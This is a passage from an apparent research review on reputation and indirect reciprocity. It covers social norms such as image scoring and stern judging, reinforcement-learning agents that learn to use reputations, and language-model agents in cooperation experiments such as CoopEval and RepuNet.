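The condition becomes stricter when chance decides who needs help. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models agents that are equally likely to be donor or recipient in any round. An agent that has refused keeps its bad reputation until its next turn as donor, and it may not need help before then. Its expected loss is wqb/(2 − w), so helping is worthwhile only if the average number of rounds exceeds (qb + c)/(qb − c). For b = 2, c = 1 and q = 1, the threshold is three rounds instead of two.

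Real scores also react less sharply than a good or bad label. With a moving average that keeps a share λ of the old score, one failure lowers the score by 1 − λ, and the effect fades with each later job. If an agent's chance of getting help equals its score, the condition becomes:

w(1 − λ)qb / (1 − wλ) ≥ c

At b = 2, c = 1 and q = 1, an agent must expect about 4 rounds on average for cooperation to be worthwhile if λ is 0.7, 11 if it is 0.9 and 101 if it is 0.99. A long memory spreads the penalty for cheating so far into the future that a short-lived agent can ignore it. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* similarly finds that cooperation needs a higher ratio of b to c when reputations react weakly to conduct, or when agents react weakly to reputations.

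### Judging a refusal

So far, agents have refused to help anyone with a bad reputation. But that is also a refusal, and the population needs a social norm for judging it. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, compare four norms, which give the donor these new reputations:

| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
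|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Image scoring uses only first-order information, meaning what the donor did. The other three norms also use second-order information, the recipient's reputation. A third-order norm also uses the donor's previous reputation. There are 4 possible first-order norms, 16 second-order norms and 256 third-order norms.

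The Beta score and other formulas that count good and bad jobs use first-order information. To apply a second-order norm, an operator would have to record whom an agent refused and what reputation that party had at the time.

### Image scoring

In Nowak and Sigmund's main simulation, a donor's score rises by 1 if it helps and falls by 1 if it refuses. Helping takes c = 0.1 from the donor's payoff and adds b = 1 to the recipient's. Each of 100 agents starts with a score of 0 and helps only recipients whose score reaches its personal threshold. Agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, which inherit their parent's threshold. With an average of 2.5 interactions per agent in each generation, every agent had a threshold of 0 after 166 generations, so they all helped newcomers and any agent that had helped at least as often as it had refused.

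Cooperation was less secure when offspring occasionally mutated to a different threshold. Unconditional helpers spread by chance, because they did as well as the discriminating agents around them. Defectors then invaded and exploited them until discriminating agents took over again. When only about ten agents saw each interaction, the share of cooperative thresholds fell from 90% in populations of 20 to 47% in populations of 50 and 18% in populations of 100.

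The underlying problem is that an agent that refuses to help a cheat damages its own score. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* makes this precise for games with many rounds. If everyone helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, a good reputation is worth exactly b under any first- or second-order norm. Agents will keep discriminating only if the reputation gained by helping is worth more than c when the recipient is good and less than c when the recipient is bad. The table gives both values, and also the share of agents, calculated from the paper's equations, that would have a good reputation in the long run if observers assigned the wrong label 2% of the time.

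| Norm | Value of reputation gained by helping a good recipient | Value of reputation gained by helping a bad recipient | Agents with a good reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | b | b | 50% |
| Shunning | b | 0 | 50% |
| Simple standing | b | 0 | 98% |
| Stern judging | b | −b | 98% |

Under image scoring, an agent should help everybody, including cheats, if a good score is worth the cost of helping, and nobody if it isn't. Either way, agents have no reason to discriminate, so cheats go unpunished.

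One mistake can set off a chain of refusals. If agent A means to help but its server crashes, B refuses A for its bad score and gets a bad score too, then C refuses B, and so on. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* credits Leimar and Hammerstein, and Panchanathan and Boyd, with showing that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once such errors occur. Shunning gives agents a reason to discriminate but leads to the same chain of refusals, so half the population ends up with a bad reputation.

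*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) defends image scores with a model in which agents choose whom to help instead of facing a randomly assigned recipient. Cooperation in this model is almost complete. Many marketplaces work more like this, because a buyer that passes over a seller doesn't get a bad rating for it. In those marketplaces, a simple count of good and bad jobs may be enough. The problem with image scoring returns if agents receive requests from others and the system records every refusal.

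### Standing, stern judging and the leading eight

Simple standing solves the problem by giving an agent a bad reputation only when it refuses to help a good recipient. Refusing a bad recipient is justified, so B keeps its good reputation when it refuses A after the server crash, and the chain stops. A regains its good reputation by helping the next good recipient.

Under stern judging, agents also get a bad reputation for helping a bad recipient. In every situation, exactly one of the two actions leads to a good reputation. *Stern-Judging* argues that this lack of ambiguity explains why the norm emerged from natural selection and mutation in its model. An agent that chooses the wrong action is always punished, but it is always forgiven if it acts correctly the next time.

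Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for all the norms that can keep cooperation stable. According to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, their search covered every norm up to the third order with two reputations, good and bad. That means 256 ways of judging an action, each of which they could pair with 16 ways of choosing one. Eight combinations, now called the leading eight, could maintain full cooperation and keep out free riders. They judge donors as follows:

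| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | After helping | After refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | good | bad |
| Bad | Good | good | bad |
| Good | Bad | depends on the norm | good |
| Bad | Bad | depends on the norm | depends on the norm |

The three entries that vary give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms, including simple standing and stern judging. Another is Staying, which Sasaki, Okada and Nakai study in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2017). Under Staying, a donor's reputation doesn't change when the recipient is bad, whatever the donor does. An operator could apply it by ignoring refusals to deal with agents below some score.

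If errors are rare, the leading eight need only b > c. Sixteen other norms also support full cooperation but need b > 2c. Under these sixteen, an agent with a bad reputation refuses to help good recipients and still recovers its reputation. The agent therefore avoids the cost of helping while its reputation is bad, so a good reputation is worth only b − c.

### Universal defection

None of these norms guarantees cooperation. If no agent helps others, a good reputation brings no benefit, so no agent has a reason to earn one. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) call this equilibrium trivial because any agent that starts helping is immediately worse off.

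In Nowak and Sigmund's model with full information, other agents benefit from discriminating only if discriminators already make up more than c(2 − w)/(bw) of the population. At b = 2, c = 1 and an average of ten rounds, this threshold is 61%. Longer games lower it towards 50%, but never below. A new marketplace with an excellent scoring rule could therefore stay uncooperative because too few participants use the scores.

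*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice if others cooperate but a bad one if they don't. Cooperation is easier to achieve here than in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is best whatever others do, but agents that learn by trial and error may still not reach the better equilibrium, in which everyone cooperates.

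### When everyone sees the same mistakes

Errors do limited harm as long as all agents share the same opinion of each other. For stern judging, *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* derives the condition:

b/c > 1 / ((1 − ε)(1 − e)(1 − 2μ))

Here ε is the chance that a refusal looks like help, e is the chance that an agent tries to help but fails, and μ is the chance that the observer assigns the wrong label. A judge that approves a fifth of bad work, like the language model in the earlier example, has an ε of 0.2. With no other errors, b must be at least 25% larger than c. If 10% of attempts to help also fail and 10% of labels are wrong, b must be 74% larger. Wrong labels are the most harmful errors because they deny agents a reward for helping and reward them for refusing. At b = 2 and c = 1, cooperation is no longer stable once a quarter of labels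 are wrong.

### Private opinions

Agents that keep their own records may disagree about who is good. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight strategies are no longer stable when this happens. Those that still evolved could not sustain full cooperation.

*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that one disagreement leads to others. Suppose A wrongly believes that B is bad, while everyone else believes that B is good. C then helps B. Under stern judging, A now thinks C is bad too, while the others think C is good. The same split will occur over the next agent that helps C. Under simple standing, A would still think well of C, because helping a bad recipient doesn't harm a donor's reputation.

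Stern judging's strictness makes it very effective when reputations are public but is a weakness when they are private. Murase and Hilbe's equations cover the case where a single random observer sees each interaction and tells nobody. With a 2% error rate, agents that use stern judging hold a good opinion of only half the population, and their opinions are no more informative than coin tosses. Under simple standing, 87.5% of opinions are good. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* also finds that private assessment works only with norms that let an agent keep its good reputation after helping a bad recipient. Four of the leading eight norms allow this, but stern judging doesn't.

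Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative norm, however lenient, is stable if agents' opinions are completely independent. A donor's reputation depends on what an observer thinks of the recipient, and with independent opinions the donor can't predict that from its own view. Refusing recipients it considers bad therefore does no more for its reputation than refusing the same number at random. Its best choice is to help everyone or no one, just as under image scoring.

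The proof covers a population with a single norm and a few agents that deviate from it. A mixture of norms might do better. In earlier studies, agents using simple standing could coexist with agents that always help while keeping out agents that always refuse. But nobody knows whether such a mixture would survive against a wider range of strategies.

Opinions become more alike if many agents watch the same interaction. When everyone sees every action but sometimes misjudges it, simple standing is stable if b/c is between 1 and about 2. The upper limit arises because, when errors are rare, a recipient that one agent considers bad has about an even chance of being considered good by another. Helping such a recipient earns a reputation worth b/2 on average, so once b exceeds 2c, agents do better by helping everyone, and discrimination between good and bad recipients breaks down.

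### Gossip and public scores

Agents can also reduce disagreement by talking to each other. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, which Murase and Hilbe restate, agents sometimes replace their opinion of a third party with somebody else's. If opinions are independent, the chance that a second agent disagrees with a good opinion equals the share of bad opinions in the population. Under stern judging with b = 2, c = 1 and a 2% error rate, discrimination becomes stable once gossip cuts this chance by about 27%, and 67% of opinions are then good. A cut of 63% raises the share of good opinions to 94%, close to the 98% reached when agents agree completely. Cooperation therefore needs a fair amount of agreement, but far less than complete agreement.

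A public institution can produce agreement directly. In *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, several observers each judge an agent from a different interaction, and the institution announces a good reputation if enough of them agree. If five observers make independent mistakes 10% of the time and the majority decides, the announcement will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Using five copies of the same language model would reduce errors much less, since their mistakes would not be independent.

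These results support global scores, which automatically give every agent the same opinion. Personalised scores give an agent a weaker reason to behave well if customers disagree about whom to punish. Distributed systems such as TRAVOS fall in between, because witness reports bring opinions closer together without making them identical.

In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) found that private opinions can agree well enough to maintain cooperation without gossip or an institution, if each agent judges others on several actions and tolerates an occasional bad one. Software agents with access to transaction logs could do this with little effort.

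Much recent theory still assumes that everyone has the same opinion of each agent. The stability conditions published in 2025 rely on this assumption, and so does *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026), in which a single observer judges each interaction and the whole population adopts that judgment. The assumption fits a central registry fairly well, but not a network in which agents keep their own records.

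### Reputations that wear away

In the donation game, agents know one another's motives, and a reputation only shows who deserves help. Economists also study reputations that form when agents are uncertain about one another's motives. Suppose some translators are committed to careful work, while others are strategic and work carefully only when it is profitable. A strategic translator can profit by working carefully and letting customers think it may be committed.

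Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that the prospect of a good score cannot make cooperation worthwhile forever. Their result applies to a long-lived seller whose type never changes and whose customers see the full history of results. Those results must be noisy, so that careful work sometimes fails and careless work sometimes succeeds, but informative enough to reveal the seller's behaviour over time. The seller must also have a short-run reason to work carelessly when customers expect careful work. Under these conditions, customers eventually become certain that a strategic seller is not committed to careful work.

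A seller has less reason to take care once its reputation is very good. Suppose careful jobs fail 10% of the time and careless ones 30%, and customers are 99% sure that a translator is committed to taking care. Even if they expect strategic translators to be careless, one failure lowers their belief only to about 97%. The translator can therefore cut corners on a job with almost no harm to its reputation, but if it keeps doing so, its failure rate will gradually reveal that it isn't committed. If customers are only 50% sure, one failure lowers their belief to 25%, which gives the translator a much stronger reason to take care.

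The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes, and a patient seller may profit from its reputation for a long time before then. It also doesn't rule out lasting cooperation. Even after customers learn that a seller is strategic, the seller can keep working carefully if the threat of losing business makes that worthwhile, as in the donation game.

A reputation can also last if customers always have some reason to doubt what type of seller they face, for instance because the type sometimes changes without their knowledge. An owner who might replace an agent's model at any time creates this doubt. Showing customers less of the seller's history can also keep them unsure. *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) studies an operator that sees every result but publishes only one of a limited number of ratings. With a suitable rating system, the seller's reputation can keep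 its value indefinitely, because customers never see enough of the history to become certain of its type.

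## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning learn to use reputations?

Game theory shows when cooperation is stable once agents have adopted it, but agents that learn by trial and error may never adopt it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards whatever has paid best. Q-learning is one of the simplest methods. The agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation, such as cooperating with a partner labelled "good", and after every move it updates the entry it used:

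new value = old value + β × (reward + γ × best value available next − old value)

The learning rate β sets how fast new results replace old ones, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value. With a small probability ε, it explores by picking an action at random, in case another action gives a higher reward.

A learner can fail where an ideal player would succeed. Some of its defections are random moves. Its partners are learning too, so the values it learned from their earlier behaviour go out of date. And if everyone defects, a learner that tries cooperating gets a lower reward and goes back to defecting.

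### Ten learners under a good norm

Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether Q-learners would cooperate if a central observer assigned reputations reliably. Ten agents met in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner b. The observer labelled each agent by stern judging and made a mistake once in a thousand labels. The agents only had to learn how to respond to the labels. Each run had 10,000 episodes of 200 encounters, and the researchers averaged results over 20 runs. They kept exploration at 10%, so even an agent that had learned to cooperate would defect about 5% of the time.

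At b = 5, cooperation was negligible, and the agents did about as badly as under a norm that labels everyone bad. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful strategies from one another, predict 70–75% cooperation in the same conditions. Even at b = 10, the reinforcement learners reached only about 40% cooperation.

Much of this is due to the first few episodes, when all agents still act more or less at random. A learner then receives help half the time, whatever its label. At b = 5 it earns an average of 1.5 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting, so it learns to defect. Once most agents have learned this, universal defection sustains itself.

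### What a label means

To cooperate with one another, agents have to agree on what the labels mean. Suppose some agents cooperate only with partners labelled "good" and others only with partners labelled "bad". Under stern judging, the first type always earns the label "good" and the second always earns "bad". Agents of the same type can cooperate fully, but agents of different types defect against each other, so only about half of all moves are cooperative in an evenly split population. Anastassacos and colleagues call this a coordination problem. If agents also assign the labels themselves, they face a second one, agreeing on which actions deserve which label.

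Their first remedy is to add fixed agents that always cooperate with "good" partners and defect against "bad" ones. At b = 5, cooperation rose suddenly once these agents made up 20% of the population, and the same share was enough in populations of other sizes. This is almost exactly the figure given by the earlier condition for helping to be worthwhile, w × q × b ≥ c. If w is close to 1 and q is the share of partners that act on the labels, q must reach about c/b, which is 1/5. The learners learned the same rule as the fixed agents instead of cooperating with everyone, because stern judging penalises helping a bad partner.

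The second remedy, introspection, changes the reward:

reward = α × payoff from the encounter + (1 − α) × payoff against a copy of itself

At b = 5, an agent that cooperates with its copy gets 4 from the second payoff, and one that defects gets 0. This removes much of the dilemma, but it doesn't settle what the labels mean, because both types of agent do equally well against their copies. Cooperation reached 75% at best, but with α at 0.6 and 5% fixed agents it reached at least 90%. The formula gives the real encounter a weight of α, whereas in the accompanying discussion a higher α means more introspection, so anyone reusing that setting should test both directions.

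A marketplace operator can apply the fixed-agent remedy alone, by running the agents itself and paying for the helpful jobs they do. The introspection remedy requires every owner to train its agent on something other than profit, and an owner gains by leaving that to the others.

### Agents that assign the reputations

Anastassacos and colleagues then removed the central observer. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent labelled both players and received no reward for it. Without help, the agents learned to defect. When half of the population followed a fixed strategy, the learners cooperated with one another only 30% of the time. Adding introspection raised cooperation to 80%, and in 75% of cases the agents settled on image scoring. In theory, agents have no reason to discriminate under that norm, but here the fixed half of the population discriminated regardless of reward.

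Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, achieved cooperation without fixed agents. Their method, LR2, gives each agent one neural network that chooses actions and another that rates its neighbours between 0 and 1. They placed 400 agents on a grid, each playing against four neighbours. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 1.3, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.3, 98% of actions were cooperative, compared with none among agents without reputations.

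However, LR2 builds in a strong incentive by multiplying each agent's payoff by a factor that depends on its reputation. In one setting the factor is 0.6 + 0.4 × reputation, so a defector with a reputation of 0 that exploits a cooperator learns from a reward of 0.78 instead of 1.3. A cooperator with a perfect reputation gets 1 from the same partner, which removes the temptation to defect. When agents could see reputations but learned from their actual payoffs, cooperation in this game fell to 0%. It survived, at 95%, only in a milder game with T = 1.1 and S = −0.1.

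LR2 also depends on nearly all agents using its adjusted reward. In a slightly harsher game (S = −0.33), cooperation was 82% when all agents used the adjusted reward, 35% when a tenth of them ignored it and 0% when three tenths did. Cooperation also fell to 1% when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four. In an open market, where owners choose their own training objectives, more than a tenth of agents would probably ignore the adjusted reward.

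In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that LR2's factor can also discourage cooperation. If a cooperator's partner defects, a perfect reputation leaves the cooperator's loss unchanged, while a poor one reduces it. Their method, COOPER, has no reputation bonus. Each of ten agents combines its neighbours' opinions with its last two encounters with a partner, and learns from game payoffs both how to form a reputation and how to act on it. The designers still built in some agreement by adding a training term that pulls each agent's opinions towards its neighbours' average.

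COOPER agents learned to cooperate with each other at b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, while agents trained with PPO, a standard learning method without reputations, ended up defecting. Cooperation dropped noticeably when the researchers removed the exchange of opinions. It never emerged when they removed direct experience, which left the agents with nothing to base their opinions on.

In a network where everyone was connected, the trained agents tended to defect against partners they had recently cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected against. This looks more like taking turns than rewarding good conduct. One agent might also treat a score of 0.7 as a good reputation while another did not, which would make it hard for an operator to publish scores that newcomers could use.

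A single COOPER agent did better at joining a population with established rules. Song and colleagues placed one among nine agents that defected against anyone with a reputation of 0.5 or less, on a scale from −1 to 1. It learned to cooperate until its reputation rose above 0.5. It then rated the agents that cooperated in return highly, which led them to cooperate with one another. In a mixed population, it cooperated slightly less with agents that cooperated unconditionally, apparently because it had learned that they would cooperate anyway.

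### Tracing a reward back to an action

A good reputation benefits an agent late and through other agents. For example, a translator does careful work, the customer reports it, and a third party reads the report and offers the translator a job a week later. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Reciprocity Gradient* that standard methods struggle with this chain because they learn only from an action and a much later reward, which is mixed with the effects of many other actions. In their tests, whenever the best policy depended on the partner's reputation, LR2 and three standard methods all settled on acting the same way regardless of it.

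Their alternative method fits a model of every other agent's behaviour from public observations. The learner then calculates how a small change in its own conduct would alter what others report, how those reports would alter later partners' actions, and how much it would gain as a result. The learner earned 99% of the reward available from full cooperation. When each pair could meet only once in each role, so that reputation was the only link between encounters, it earned 79%. In that case it still responded to its partners' reputations, but it rated everyone the same whatever they did.

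Lin and colleagues trained one learner against agents that never changed. Their results therefore show that an agent can learn to use an existing reputation system, but not that a population of such learners would create one, which is the harder half of the problem. The learner also chooses its reports to increase its own income, and nothing in the method makes those reports honest.

### Exploration and social learning

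Since random defections can ruin a good reputation, an agent with more to lose might explore less. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, tested this with 40,000 Q-learners on a grid. Reputations ran from 0 to 100, and each agent adjusted its exploration according to how its own compared with its neighbours' average:

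exploration rate = ε₀^(1 + tanh(d))

Here ε₀ is the basic exploration rate and d is the agent's lead over its neighbours, divided by 100. With a basic rate of 2%, an agent 50 points behind its neighbours explores about 12% of the time, and an agent 50 points ahead about 0.3%. Agents with bad reputations therefore try cooperating more often, and those with good reputations defect by accident less often. Cooperation rose compared with a fixed rate, and fell when the researchers reversed the rule so that agents with good reputations explored more.

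In the main runs, an agent's own reputation also made up 60% of its reward. Both effects kept their direction when the researchers removed this part of the reward. However, the agents' learned choices depended only on their own last action, and they never saw a partner's reputation. The experiment therefore shows that reputation can make learning steadier, but it provides little evidence about whether agents learn to use reputations.

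Li and colleagues found that cooperation was lowest at intermediate basic rates of exploration. A little randomness helped agents correct early mistakes, but more of it disrupted groups of cooperators. When all choices were random, half of them were cooperative by definition.

Some agents could also exploit others even when average cooperation was high. With a moderate reward for reputation, about 60% of agents cooperated, and the grid settled into something like a checkerboard of reputable cooperators next to disreputable defectors. In one such case, an agent got a higher immediate reward by cooperating if none of its four neighbours cooperated, and by defecting if at least one did. The defectors' bad reputations did not protect the cooperators, because the cooperators couldn't leave.

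Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, used reputation to decide how much agents care about each other. If r is the average reputation of an agent's neighbours on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

reward = (1 − r) × own payoff + r × neighbours' average payoff

Each game gives an agent 1 for mutual cooperation, 1 + t for exploiting a cooperator, −t for being exploited and 0 for mutual defection. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by an average of t per game and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + t)/4. Cooperating is therefore immediately worthwhile when the neighbours' average reputation, r, exceeds 4t/(1 + 5t), which is 0.54 at t = 0.42.

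In a population of 10,000, agents could reach full cooperation for values of t up to 0.42. Beyond that, cooperation collapsed abruptly. At t = 0.47, some runs ended with about 80% cooperation and others with none, depending on whether a large enough cluster of cooperators survived the early rush to defect. Near this boundary, recovery could take more than 100,000 steps, so an operator that saw almost no cooperation after a few thousand deals could not tell whether it would recover.

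The designers again built in much of the agents' motive. An agent whose neighbours all have perfect reputations ignores its own payoff completely, and a firm is unlikely to want this from an agent that sells on its behalf.

### Cooperation that leaves a group out

Agents can cooperate at a high rate overall while excluding a minority. Smit and Santos divided agents into a majority of 90% and a minority of 10%, and let both the norm and the agents treat insiders differently from outsiders. They measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's. For software agents, a group could be all those that run on one provider's model.

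They first checked all 65,536 combinations of a norm and a strategy for each group. In some stable combinations, the majority helped only its own members and the minority helped nobody. Donors then helped in about 81% of encounters, since 90% of donors were in the majority and 90% of the agents they met were too. The minority received no help, so fairness was 0. Cooperation within the minority was unstable when the majority defected, but the majority could still cooperate when the minority defected.

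Making the norm neutral between groups was neither sufficient nor necessary for cooperation that was both fair and widespread. Neutral norms produced high fairness, but sometimes because hardly anyone cooperated. Some biased norms supported fair and almost universal cooperation, because agents that ignored group membership could do well under them.

Smit and Santos then trained 50 Q-learners, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority, for 250,000 encounters. They ran each setting 50 times, with a 10% exploration rate and a 1% error rate for both actions and labels. An agent that received help credited it to its own last action as a donor. The designers supplied this shortcut to link rewards to reputation.

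Even at a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 10, the learners failed to reach fair cooperation under several norms that theory had rated fair and cooperative. Stern judging came close to the theoretical result fairly consistently. A mixed norm that used stern judging within groups and simple standing between them led to three different patterns of behaviour about equally often. At lower benefits, success under stern judging depended heavily on how many agents started out cooperative. An operator should therefore track results for each group separately, because a neutral scoring rule may still lead to unequal treatment.

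### Scoring agents that make mistakes

Smit and Santos conclude that learners need a strict norm. A likely reason is that a lenient norm such as simple standing lets an agent help everybody without harming its reputation. Learners can then drift into unconditional help, which makes defection profitable. But Ren and colleagues found the reverse when they imposed the standard norms on their grid, at T = 1.3 and S = −0.33:

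| Source of the reputations | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Learned by the agents (LR2) | 82% |
| Image scoring | 80% |
| Simple standing | 52% |
| Shunning | 3% |
| Stern judging | 0% |

The difference probably comes from how the agents interact. In Smit and Santos's study, each donor faced one recipient and could refuse to help a bad one without hurting anyone else. On Ren and colleagues' grid, an agent chose a single action for all four neighbours. If two were good and two were bad, stern judging meant that either action would be judged bad towards two of them. A strict norm therefore suits markets where agents deal with one partner at a time, while a simple count of good and bad actions is safer where one action affects many partners. In the table, LR2's learned ratings improved on plain image scoring by only two percentage points.

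A rule can be strict about which actions count as bad and still forgive them quickly, as stern judging does by restoring a good label after one correct action. Li and colleagues tested a rule that combines severity with quick recovery. An agent with a reputation of at least 50 lost three points for defecting, and one below 50 gained three for cooperating, while all other changes were one point. Agents cooperated more under this rule than when all changes were the same size, and their cooperation was less vulnerable to exploration.

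The length of the penalty matters because an observer can't tell whether a failure was exploration, an error or an attempt to cheat. Suppose failures are independent, and a well-meaning learner fails on 5% of its jobs because it explores, while a cheat fails on 50%. The table shows how often each would have a good label under different rules.

| Requirement for a good label | Well-meaning learner | Cheat |
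|---|---|---|
| Last job good | 95% | 50% |
| Last 3 jobs all good | 86% | 13% |
| Last 10 jobs all good | 60% | 0.1% |
| At least 8 of the last 10 good | 99% | 5% |

Judging an agent by its last job alone lets the cheat pass half the time. Requiring ten good jobs in a row stops the cheat but also rejects the learner 40% of the time. A longer record with some tolerance separates them best, although an agent that knows the rule can cheat on two jobs in every ten and keep its good label. Tolerance also gives a learner less feedback from each job, because one more success or failure often leaves the label unchanged. An operator can reduce this problem by showing agents their running count as well as the label.

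Forgiving failures caused by exploration makes more sense when a score is used to motivate agents than when it is used to choose between them. A dangerous error in a translated manual is just as dangerous to the customer if the translator was exploring, so a score that predicts reliability should count that failure in full. The penalty can still be short, so that the agent has a reason to return to careful work. Owners can also prevent many of these failures by letting their agents explore in simulations or on test jobs, and turning exploration off before the agents serve paying customers.

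## How do language-model agents behave when they can see each other's reputations?

Unlike the Q-learners in the last section, which started out acting at random, agents built on language models start with what their models learned from text about fairness, reputation and the prisoner's dilemma itself. They can also use a partner's record written in plain words. But how much they cooperate varies widely between experiments. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents that could see their partners' records cooperated 41% of the time in the CoopEval experiment and 93% of the time in RepuNet.

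Some of the variation in cooperation comes from differences between models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that people typically cooperate 20–50% of the time in prisoner's dilemma studies. All twelve models tested fell outside that range, cooperating either far more than people do or not at all, so a cooperation rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

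### CoopEval: agents that see past moves

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every agent to maximise its own total points. In the reputation experiments, each agent met a new, randomly chosen partner in every round and saw that partner's actions from the last three rounds. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8.

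The agents played four social dilemmas. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the earlier importer and translator example. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds. In the public goods game, three players can pay into a pool that grows by half and is then split equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the cheaper seller gets a bonus of 2 and the other pays a penalty of 2.

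The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what agents earn if they all defect and 1 is what they earn if they all cooperate. "Deeper histories" also cover what the partner's earlier partners had done, and so on. The rows for single games show the published payoffs converted to the same scale.

| Game | No history | Partner's history | Deeper histories | Same partner every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
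| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| **Average** | **0.07** | **0.32** | **0.23** | **0.59** |

Histories helped a great deal in the trust game but not at all in the traveler's dilemma. One possible reason is that a past price of 4 is neither clearly cooperative nor clearly greedy, so agents may be unable to interpret it.

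Weak incentives can't explain the low cooperation rates. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile when the probability of another round is at least 0.5, provided everyone refuses to help known cheats. The agents could also use histories when cheating was less tempting. In a stag hunt, seeing the partner's history raised the average payoff from 3.67 to 4.96 points, a slightly larger increase than repeated play with one partner produced.

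In the four dilemmas, the agents didn't seem to reward good records. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. If that pattern held in a market, an agent would get the best treatment before it had done anything. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because agents lacked a history only in the first round, and by later rounds they had also seen how the rest of the population behaved.

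Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons that agents gave for their decisions. In the reputation experiments, agents cited uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58% of decisions and hardly ever cited reciprocity. They did cite reciprocity occasionally when they kept the same partner.

More information often made things worse. In theory, deeper histories should help, because they let an agent tell cheating from a justified refusal to help a cheat. In practice they lowered the average payoff from 0.32 to 0.23. Tewolde and colleagues also varied the length of the history in the prisoner's dilemma:

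| Rounds of history | Cooperation with partner's history | Cooperation with deeper histories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 54% |
| 3 | 41% | 36% |
| 4 | 42% | 41% |

Two rounds worked better than three or four, but four worked no worse than three, so the evidence that shorter is better comes from only one setting in one game. Each figure is based on only three runs. Cooperation was also highest at the lowest continuation probability, 0.7, which is the opposite of what theory predicts.

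Average payoffs were higher under other arrangements than when agents could see each other's past moves. They reached about 0.7 when agents could delegate their moves to a mediator with published rules, and 0.8 when agents could sign contracts that attached payments to actions. An operator that can enforce contracts may therefore get better results from them than from sharing histories.

### RepuNet: agents that judge, gossip and choose

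*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports far more cooperation with RepuNet, a system in which agents form opinions of each other from what they have seen. After each encounter, an agent writes a short verdict on its partner, with a score between −1 and 1. It also updates its record of its own reputation and decides whether to keep the partner as a contact. If it judges that the encounter went well or badly, it can gossip to another agent, which rates the gossip's credibility before updating its own opinion.

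Ren and colleagues tested twenty GPT-4o mini agents in three scenarios: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary scheme to reduce electricity use, and an investment game in which a trustee can break its promise about sharing the returns. They ran each scenario five times and measured cooperation over the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity scheme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
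| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four percentage points once agents formed reputations from their own encounters. A large population whose members rarely meet would be a better test of gossip, as it would be of the witness reports in RAPS.

Removing reputations reduced cooperation much more. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20%, but their figures show this only when they removed gossip as well. With gossip alone, results varied widely between runs, especially in the investment game.

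About 90% of the gossip in the electricity scenario was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with people's habit of passing on complaints. But about 85% of the agents were taking part in the scheme by the end, so most had earned praise. Finding out whether the models avoid criticism would require comparing what they say about agents that cooperate and agents that don't.

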